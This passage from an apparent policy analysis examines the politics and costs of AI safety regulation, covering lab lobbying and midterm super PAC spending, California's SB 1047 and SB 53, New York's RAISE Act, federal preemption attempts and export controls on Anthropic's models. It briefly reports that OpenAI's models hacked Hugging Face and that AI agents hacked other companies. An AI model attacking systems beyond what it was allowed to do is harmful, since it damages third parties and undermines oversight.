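These rules weaken the claim that only Western labs face regulation, but they don't show that Chinese labs face an equal burden. The 2023 rules mostly concern political content and don't cover models used only inside a company. The export controls are still a proposal. A Chinese lab could therefore comply with both without slowing its most advanced research.

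Copying also affects how much American labs would lose by slowing down. Many observers believe that Chinese labs have progressed partly through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, though several of the labs deny it. If Chinese labs do depend on American models, slower American progress would slow them too. For example, if a 10% slowdown in the United States caused a 5% slowdown in China, a seven-month American lead would last about 12 years, compared with about 6 if China did not slow down.

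Some safety measures can protect a lead over foreign rivals. California requires large developers to explain how they prevent the theft of unreleased models, and good security makes those models harder for foreign governments and criminals to copy. A lab that skipped this work to move faster might let its rivals steal its progress.

Abiri argues that giving up safety for speed is pointless when rivals can catch up within months. This is a good objection to cutting safeguards for a small gain in speed, but a poor defence of a long pause by one country, which would lose its lead just as quickly. Losing that lead could increase the danger if the country would have used the extra months to make more powerful models safe.

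### Moving abroad, or staying out of the market

The EU AI Act's duties apply to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it developed the model. A lab can't avoid them by moving its researchers to another country; it would have to give up its European customers. Even if compliance cost $14 million a year, a lab with a gross margin of 85% would need only about $16.5 million in European sales to cover it.

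Abiri goes further and claims that investment flows towards regulated markets. If so, regulation may not be the cause, since rich countries tend to have both more investment and more rules. But the pattern suggests that companies value large markets enough to accept a good deal of regulation. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that the company might leave the EU, according to a Reuters report that Abiri cites, but it stayed.

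Companies are more likely to delay a product than to leave a market. Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023 but didn't launch it in the EU until July. Apple brought Apple Intelligence to European iPhones in 2025, months after its American launch. In 2024, Meta refused to license its new image-reading Llama models to companies based in the EU. These decisions mainly concerned data protection or competition law, and they all came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. They show that European customers can lose access to AI products, but not that safety rules would cause this.

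Large fines give companies that sell little in a market a stronger reason to stay out of it. The EU can fine a large company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, however little the company sells in Europe. If a lab makes 3.5% of its sales in the EU at an 85% gross margin, one maximum fine would take a full year of its gross profit there. A lab that makes a quarter of its sales there at the same margin would lose about 14% of that profit. The threat of losing market access is therefore most effective against companies that already have many customers in the market.

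The threat of losing market access is least persuasive to a foreign developer that gives its models away. A Chinese lab with no European sales has little to lose if the EU bans its model, and Europeans could still download copies from elsewhere. Regulators could instead pressure the cloud companies that run the model for business customers, since those companies have European revenue to protect. That would reduce ordinary commercial use but would not stop a determined criminal from running the model privately.

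## How do AI labs lobby over safety rules?

AI labs write to legislators about particular bills and send lobbyists to meet officials. Their executives and investors also fund political groups that try to elect sympathetic candidates, and these groups have spent far more than the labs have spent on lobbying. The labs sometimes disagree about rules. Anthropic endorsed California's safety law in 2025, while OpenAI lobbied against it. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to make the law stricter.

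### Lobbyists in Washington

OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, according to Financial Times figures in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). OpenAI's spending had nearly doubled in a year and Anthropic's had nearly tripled.

The totals agree with the companies' quarterly filings. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent $1.2 million in the second quarter and Anthropic nearly $2 million, which leaves about $1 million and $1.5 million for the first quarter. Both companies set records in the third quarter, when OpenAI spent $1.53 million and Anthropic $2.11 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Their nine-month totals are therefore about $3.8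 million and $5.6 million.

The largest technology companies still spend more, but their spending has grown much more slowly. The 2023 figures below come from Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023).

| Company | July–September 2023 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Google | $3.0 million | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2.3 million | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | At least $0.05 million | Nearly $2 million |

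Google and Microsoft probably spent similar amounts on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, and Microsoft has spent at least $2 million in every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

The $5.6 million Anthropic spent on lobbying is less than 0.02% of its revenue over the same nine months, and about what a frontier lab might spend in a year complying with safety laws. Spending that much just to avoid a compliance bill of the same size would make little sense, so the company must have more at stake in Washington than compliance costs. Axios reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, and its models went offline while it negotiated. A few days of lost sales could cost the company more than several years of lobbying.

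### What the filings leave out

Lobbying filings list the bills and topics discussed but often don't show which side the company was on. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that the amount spent doesn't show whether the lobbying worked.

Many of the topics AI companies lobby on have little to do with safety. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists discussed children's online safety, export controls and a bill to make data-centre developers pay for the electricity their sites use. OpenAI's lobbyists discussed copyright, as well as safety oversight, cybersecurity tests for advanced models and antitrust protection for labs that share information. Nvidia spent $2.15 million and lobbied on topics including 6G networks and quantum computing.

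For some companies, energy is the main concern. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that Amazon, which spent more than $4 million in a single quarter, lobbied on data centres, the electricity grid and energy production, and that Oracle lobbied on power for AI data centres. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) reports that Washington's lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, but that figure covers all AI issues. In 2023, groups that listed AI in their filings already included the record industry's trade association, which was worried about copyright, and the major sports leagues.

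The filings by OpenAI and Anthropic also cover only federal lobbying, so the totals leave out what the labs spent on lobbying the state governments of California and New York, which passed their own safety laws. To learn what a lab wanted from a particular safety bill, one has to read its letters and public statements.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

Most of the political money went to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on US elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two super PAC networks fought over AI regulation in the 2026 midterms.

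The super PAC Leading the Future started in August 2025 to push for a single national AI framework that would override state laws. It copied its methods from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Its main donors are OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm owns a stake in OpenAI. It supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. Its advertisements discuss whatever voters care about, such as immigration, and need not mention AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

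Public First started a few months later to oppose it and supports candidates who want stricter rules. Its parent, Public First Action, is a non-profit that doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic gave the non-profit $20 million in February 2026 and announced another $20 million in July. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave the network $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

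Anthropic (2026) stipulated that Public First Action could use the $40 million only for public education and policy work, not to influence the election of any candidate. But the gift can still free up other money for elections. If the group had planned to spend $30 million from other donors on education, it could now spend that $30 million on elections instead.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
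|---|---|---|
| Wants | One national framework, with lighter rules | Stricter oversight |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 (85%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported these results when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Together the networks spent about 12 times as much as OpenAI and Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of the year. The figures contradict a claim by Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, quoted by Infobae, that all the money is on the side of no regulation.

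Meta planned to put $20 million into a super PAC in California and $45 million into another for state elections elsewhere. An affiliate of Leading the Future announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a federal law that would override state ones, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025).

### What the money bought

A group can raise its success rate by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake claimed to have won about 92% of its races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

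Leading the Future also supported many candidates in safe seats. If 38 of its 48 candidates were certain to win, it could have won only 3 of the other 10 races and still reported a success rate of 85%. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that the AI groups had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. In South Carolina, two committees on Leading the Future's side spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in a strongly Republican state, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

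The best-known contest was the June primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, the main sponsor of the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future about $8 million opposing him, but he lost. He might have lost even without Leading the Future's advertisements. A Montana candidate who complained to the Los Angeles Times in *'I got crushed'* (2026) faced $877,000 of the network's advertising and lost by 30 points, which is probably too large a margin for advertising alone to explain.

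Beating Bores also had drawbacks for the winners. Public First Action raised $20 million in about ten days around the primary, and its organisers credited a backlash against the spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future a second $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected. Legislators elsewhere may still have concluded that sponsoring a safety bill could lead to millions of dollars of advertising against them. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks they are now more afraid of their voters, two-thirds of whom said in an exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good.

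Winning candidates do not always support their donors' agenda. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who later supported state AI regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails.

Donors who want to prevent a law need fewer allies than donors who want to pass one. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block it. But blocking federal bills leaves state laws in force, so Leading the Future also needs Congress to pass a bill that overrides them. Supporters of the state laws can block that bill with 41 senators too.

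### Opposing a bill, amending it or replacing it

The labs set out their positions most clearly in 2024, over California bill SB 1047. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to adopt safety protocols, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill outright. It supported the aim of safe development but argued that national security was a federal matter and that states would compete with the federal government for scarce experts. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to who would enforce the safety protocols, not to their content.

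OpenAI instead listed federal measures it supported, including voluntary commitments, backing for a government AI safety institute, access to computing for researchers, and AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have imposed duties like those in SB 1047. A lab that asks for federal rules in place of a state bill may therefore be asking, in practice, for no binding rules.

Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. It objected most to a new state agency that would write detailed guidance and to penalties that developers could face before any harm occurred. The legislature removed the agency from the bill and narrowed those penalties. Anthropic (2024) then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain. It still disliked parts of the bill, including the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm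 occurred.

These amendments made the bill less costly for labs and reduced the state's power to prevent accidents. Anthropic kept the requirement that each company write a safety plan, report on it honestly and face greater liability if a poor plan contributed to a disaster. It judged that companies like itself could manage the remaining burden.

OpenAI asked California to accept other safety commitments in place of compliance with SB 53, which the state enacted in 2025. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The code is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI had just announced that it would sign.

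This would reduce duplicated work where the rules match, as Lehane said many did. The federal option is the weak point because OpenAI's agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was for tests of its models' national-security capabilities. A lab could take part in such tests without publishing a safety framework or protecting whistleblowers, both of which SB 53 requires.

| Organisation | On SB 1047 in 2024 | By late 2026 |
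|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then judged it probably worthwhile | Wants governments to be able to block dangerous releases |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Wants California to strengthen SB 53 |
| Meta | Warned it would make California unfavourable to AI | Funds super PACs for state elections |
| Andreessen Horowitz, investors | Opposed it | Its founders fund Leading the Future |

Google also wrote to Wiener with concerns about SB 1047, ThePrint reported.

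### Is the patchwork a real problem?

Companies often argue that they can't be expected to follow 50 different sets of rules. OpenAI (2025) warned that about 1,000 bills in state legislatures could create a patchwork. Anthropic agrees that frontier safety is best handled nationally, but it differed with OpenAI over what should happen until Congress acts. Anthropic (2026) opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards. Leading the Future wants a national framework with lighter rules.

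To see why the strength of the federal law matters, suppose that complying with California's law costs a lab $5 million a year, and that two other states add only $1 million each because the lab can reuse most of its documents.

| Federal law | Lab's yearly cost | Saved by ending duplication | Saved by dropping duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7 million | – | – |
| Same duties as California's | $5 million | $2 million | $0 |
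| A short yearly statement only | $0.5 million | $2 million | $4.5 million |

The patchwork argument justifies only the $2 million. If a company prefers the weakest law, it needs another reason for the remaining $4.5 million.

New York's legislators have also removed much of the duplication by copying California's wording. Leading the Future was campaigning against Bores before they did so, and called the RAISE Act an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws". Its complaint was fairer then, because the original bill would have banned the release of some high-risk models. OpenAI's figure of 1,000 bills is weaker evidence, because the company didn't object to every difference between states. In its 2024 letter, it welcomed state laws on deepfakes and bias in hiring.

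### Start-ups, China and bad timing

Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the fullest case that SB 1047 would hurt start-ups. The firm had more than $35 billion in committed capital and holdings in nearly 100 AI developers, so it knew the companies well and had money at stake. It argued that young companies routinely spent more than $100 million on training and would have to pay outside lawyers for work that large firms did in-house. It also said that fines would start at 10% of a model's computing cost and rise to 30%.

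The firm also argued that the bill would apply to start-ups that adapted other companies' models, because it covered fine-tuning that used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The Future Society estimates that OpenAI used less computation than that to train GPT-4, and the firm counted only about three existing models above that level. Few small companies could afford that much fine-tuning. The firm's stronger argument was that the bill set no threshold for some modified copies of a covered model, so a start-up might have acquired legal duties by making a minor change.

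Lehane also warned in 2025 that California's rules might drive small developers away and help Chinese companies, which he expected to ignore American state laws. As the previous section explained, neither argument is strong against SB 53, because the law costs little to comply with and largely exempts small developers.

OpenAI did not estimate compliance costs in its 2024 or 2025 letter. In 2025 it complained mainly about duplicated and inconsistent requirements. A company with good evidence that a bill would cost it billions would presumably have included the figure.

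Others argued that SB 1047 came too early. In its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the bill's requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts. Anthropic's objection was narrower. It thought safety research was changing too fast for detailed technical rules, but that such rules might make sense in two or three years.

Anthropic's argument could be checked because it gave a date. A company that calls a law premature without saying when the time would be right can repeat the objection forever. Two years later, Anthropic did ask for more, including mandatory testing, independent evaluation and a government power to slow or block the release of very dangerous models.

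### Why would a lab ask for stricter rules?

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, the law it had lobbied against a year earlier, to require labs to strengthen their computer security and monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. In September it endorsed four more California bills, including one on independent risk assessments and one on standards for AI auditors, Nair reported.

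OpenAI had good reason to change its mind and ask California for more regulation, because its own models had hacked Hugging Face that summer and it had a reputation to repair. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports a less generous explanation from Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura thought the proposal might create a "moat" around OpenAI, since smaller developers would struggle to pay for the extra staff and monitoring. But he said the protections might also be necessary.

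If the new duties exempted small developers, as SB 53's heaviest ones do, they would fall mostly on OpenAI's large rivals, whose restraint also matters most to OpenAI. OpenAI had already accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security measures. Suppose such measures cost each large lab $100 million a year. A rule requiring them would add nothing to OpenAI's costs, but every large rival would have to spend the same amount. OpenAI would gain whether it cared about safety or only about sales, so one can't infer its motive from the request alone.

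In endorsing SB 53, Anthropic (2025) openly argued that without the law, competition might put labs under growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. This is the reasoning behind a rule that binds all competitors, and Anthropic could hold it without being either selfless or cynical. The law would also change little for Anthropic, which already did most of what it required.

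Anthropic's later proposals are better evidence of conviction. In July 2026, it asked for the government to have the power to block releases. Export controls had taken its own models offline a month earlier, so it knew how much such a power could hurt its business. It also gave Public First Action $40 million, about seven times what it spent on federal lobbying in nine months. Still, proposing a strict law costs much less than obeying one, and Congress was not close to passing Anthropic's proposal.

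Critics suspect Anthropic of pushing policies that would benefit its business, according to Citation Needed, White's database of political spending. But Anthropic has repeatedly asked legislators to exempt small developers, which would not help it keep start-ups out. Amodei said the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused" of it, KQED reported.

The suspicion that Anthropic lobbies for competitive advantage fits its policy on China better than its support for rules that bind Anthropic itself. Anthropic wants tighter export controls on advanced chips and action against companies that train their models on its models' answers. Both measures would hold back foreign competitors and cost Anthropic little. But a lab that sincerely feared an authoritarian government might take the lead in AI would propose the same measures. Anthropic's support for the rules that bind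 it is more informative about its motives, because a lab that wanted only an advantage would have less reason to ask for them.

A lab's executives can also back different policies from the lab itself. OpenAI says it is independent of Leading the Future, although the Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI's global policy chief helped conceive the group. Brockman gave $25 million to a campaign against state AI laws, but within months of the Bores primary OpenAI was asking California for a stricter AI law. He cancelled his second gift because OpenAI staff objected.

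## How costly a safety rule has proved politically possible?

The AI safety laws now in force probably cost a frontier lab a few million dollars a year in testing, paperwork and audits. Legislatures in California and New York passed stricter bills, but California's governor vetoed one and New York's governor had the other cut back. Cost only partly explains which requirements were dropped, because some would have cost little. Most would have let a court, an official or an outside auditor judge whether a model was safe enough.

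### California's two bills

California's legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047) in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In September 2025 he signed SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
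| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut down every copy the developer controls | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Describe any use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Liability | Damages, plus penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, then 30% | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
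| Cloud companies | Identify customers who buy enough computation to train a covered model | No duty |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | Protection from retaliation |

The largest financial change was in liability. For a model that cost $1 billion in computation to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have sued for damages. SB 53 is stricter in one way, since the state can fine a large lab merely for failing to publish a document, whereas SB 1047's penalties based on training cost applied only if a violation caused harm or theft, or threatened public safety.

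Liability of this kind adds little to a lab's average costs if accidents are rare. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an accident that costs a lab $500 million in damages and $100 million in penalties. The average cost is $6 million a year, about the same as the cost of compliance. But the lab's investors may worry more about it having to pay all $600 million in one year than about the average.

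In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a "false sense of security". He also wanted rules based more firmly on evidence. He did not mention compliance costs, and he rejected the argument that California should leave the matter to the federal government.

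The objection about size doesn't explain why Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which also targets large models and large companies. A draft of SB 53 would have required the attorney general to propose a remedy to the legislature if smaller developers became dangerous. Legislators dropped that clause, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

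The objection about evidence fits better. The expert report Newsom commissioned after the veto came out in June 2025 and supported transparency, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. SB 53 adopted transparency and whistleblower protection. Legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to the bill in July 2025 but removed it from the final text. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, one of the two laws on AI auditors mentioned earlier, but the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary.

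### New York trims, Illinois keeps its audits

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that it be amended. The legislature's version would have banned labs from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law has no such ban, and its maximum penalties are 90% lower. An early version of the bill also required outside audits and protected whistleblowers, but the final law includes neither provision. CSIS describes whistleblower protection as highly effective and cheap, so dropping it can't have saved the labs much.

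The final law is stricter in other ways. It counts an accident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from 100 in an earlier version, and it adds loss of control over a model to the list of risks. Gluck notes that the law also lets New York's regulators write further rules. The cost of complying could therefore rise without another vote, whereas in California officials can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

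Illinois legislators kept a compulsory audit in SB 315, which shows that such a requirement can survive politically. By the rough estimate given earlier, a full audit could nearly double a lab's compliance costs.

### Europe delays the wider burden

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed their start by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for sensitive uses such as hiring and education. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, it delayed the start by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. The European Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready.

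The amendment left the duties for general-purpose models in place. The Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August as planned, six days after the amendment took effect.

But Europe has limits too. The AI Act does not require outside evaluation. Labs that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice do commit to it, unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have thought SB 1047 too burdensome at the time.

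### Five attempts to override the states

The main federal fight has been over preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Supporters have tried several routes since 2025, which Broadband Breakfast describes in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

| Attempt | What it would do | Position in late 2026 |
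|---|---|---|
| Clause in a budget bill, 2025 | Bar state AI laws for 10 years | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Challenge state laws in court and withhold some broadband funds | No court has overturned a state law |
| House draft, June 2026 | Override state laws on AI development for three years | Never became law |
| Federal Trade Commission statement, July 2026 | Declare that some state laws conflict with federal rules | Still a proposal |
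| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Bar new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it |

The rewritten FRONTIER Act would be much less useful to a company that wants lighter rules, because the federal law would be a minimum and states could keep stricter laws. Representative Lori Trahan outlined the new version in November, but her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the change, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

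Federal pressure has had some effect even without a statute. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one while Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill much like SB 53, and a state House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and the bill died in the state senate.

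Utah's bill would have added little to what a lab already spends on complying with California's law, so cost probably wasn't why it failed. Fiefia's voters did not seem to mind that he had proposed it. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that he beat a sitting state senator by 39 percentage points in a June primary and plans to bring the bill back.

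### The government takes a model offline

The costliest American intervention came from the same administration that was trying to limit state laws. In April 2026, Anthropic said that its Mythos model could find thousands of software flaws on its own, and the White House began to consider a mandatory check before release. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), labs were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps".

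The cost of delay clearly shaped the voluntary executive order that followed in June. The order invited labs to give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before a wider release. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said that officials had cut the period from 90 days so that labs could take part without delaying their models, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*. On the earlier estimate, a 90-day delay might cost a lab of Anthropic's size about $2.1 billion in gross margin, even if no rival took advantage.

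On 12 June, however, the government issued a binding order that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Mythos or Fable 5. Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards, had gone on sale earlier that week. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it announced in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for everyone.

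Officials telephoned Anthropic that afternoon and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Agencies in the same government department had tested Fable and approved it for launch only days before, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had raised the security concerns, but several officials told the Inquirer that Amazon's account was misleading and that OpenAI's best model had the same worrying abilities.

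Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had relaxed the controls (Fortune, 2026). The company had strengthened its safeguards and offered the government more early access, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

On the earlier figures, an 18-day delay to a new model would cost a company of Anthropic's October size about $0.4 billion in gross margin. Anthropic was smaller in June, so it probably lost less. Even a quarter of that estimate, $100 million, would be 20 times a $5 million compliance bill. The government imposed this cost on one company within a day, under export-control powers it already had, so no legislator had to vote for it.

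### A promise with deadlines

President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that it sets no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply.

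CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists deadlines that the White House announced in December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises, but the government still can't fine it for breaking them.

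California might be able to penalize a lab for skipping the Accord's audit if the lab had written the audit into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53. A lab can avoid that risk by leaving the audit out of the framework.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's audits | Binding from 2027 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Binding, with enforcement since August 2026 |
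| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding from 12 June 2026, mostly lifted on 30 June |
| EU code of practice, California's SB 813 | Voluntary |
| Federal access to models before release | Voluntary |
| White House Accord | Voluntary |

### Do a few organised firms get their way?

The standard political explanation for weak regulation is that its costs fall on a few firms while its benefits are spread thinly over the public. The economist Mancur Olson set out the underlying argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule costs each of five labs $100 million a year and is worth $4 a year to each of 250 million people. The public gains $1 billion a year and the labs lose $500 million, so the rule is worthwhile. But each lab has good reason to spend millions fighting it, while hardly anyone will put time into defending a benefit of $4 a year.

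The histories of SB 1047 and the RAISE Act partly fit this account. Both bills lost duties that companies had opposed, and Newsom noted in his veto message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Yet both legislatures had passed the stricter versions despite the lobbying. In each state, the companies needed to persuade only the governor, which is easier than persuading a majority of legislators.

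The Digital Omnibus is harder to explain with Olson's argument. It gave extra time to a large and varied group of companies that make or use high-risk systems, but not to the few labs that build the most powerful models, when we would expect the opposite. The large group did have one advantage, since many of its members are European and most frontier labs are American.

By the same reasoning, the attempts at preemption should have succeeded, because a few companies wanted them badly. They failed partly because their opponents were organised too. In June 2026, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year proposal. State legislators have more reason to organise than an ordinary voter with $4 at stake, because preemption would take away some of their power to make law.

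Congress does not simply do what the AI labs ask. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that by September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk were all calling for more government oversight, but Trump led the opposition. Congress did not move quickly once the labs' resistance weakened, which suggests that their resistance was not the only obstacle. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a chief executive can support oversight in general and still oppose a particular bill, and investors and other technology companies were still funding campaigns for lighter rules.

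### Public alarm

Voters' fear of AI could explain why some stricter measures advanced in 2026. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll in November said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. In another exit-poll result, two-thirds expected AI to do society more harm than good.

These answers show that voters care, but not how costly a rule they would accept. The NBC question also combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike because of electricity bills or noise. A voter who opposes a local data centre may have no opinion about safety audits.

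The order of events is better evidence. California and New York settled their laws in 2025, before the alarm over Mythos and over AI agents that hacked other companies. Illinois kept its mandatory audits in 2026. On 14 September, Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy", and 15 days later he signed an accord that included outside audits. Trahan announced her stricter version of the FRONTIER Act after Democrats had won both houses of Congress.

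Public alarm probably helped make audits acceptable, but it has not yet produced a binding federal safety law. Senator Mark Warner told the Associated Press that Congress never acts until it has a "holy heck moment". The summer's hacks caused plenty of concern but resulted in a voluntary accord.

### Was it the cost?

Compliance costs alone did not decide these cases. New York dropped whistleblower protections that would have cost little, and Utah dropped a whole bill with duties similar to California's. Illinois kept an audit requirement that may cost a lab more than all its other compliance work.

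The most that labs could lose explains more. A ban on releasing dangerous models costs nothing until an official decides that a model is too dangerous, and then each month of delay might cost $0.7 billion or more. Liability also costs a lab little unless there is an accident. SB 1047 contained both provisions. SB 53 has neither the ban nor the large penalties and mostly requires labs to publish a plan and follow it, so they had much less to fear from it.

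Timing mattered too. In 2025 Newsom had the expert report that he lacked in 2024, and Hochul had California's law to copy. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", drawing later bills towards its lighter requirements. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws. A law that matched California's may have seemed easier to defend, but the dates alone don't show that this was her reason.

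Individual office-holders had the most visible influence. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, California would now have yearly audits and a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. The votes in California and New York show that state legislatures can pass much costlier rules than today's, at least when legislators can expect the governor to soften them.

In Congress, the equivalent obstacle is Trump. From January 2027, Democrats will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of 435 House seats. A safety bill Trump was willing to sign would normally need four Republican votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Overriding his veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans.

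## Which designs lower the burden without removing the protection?

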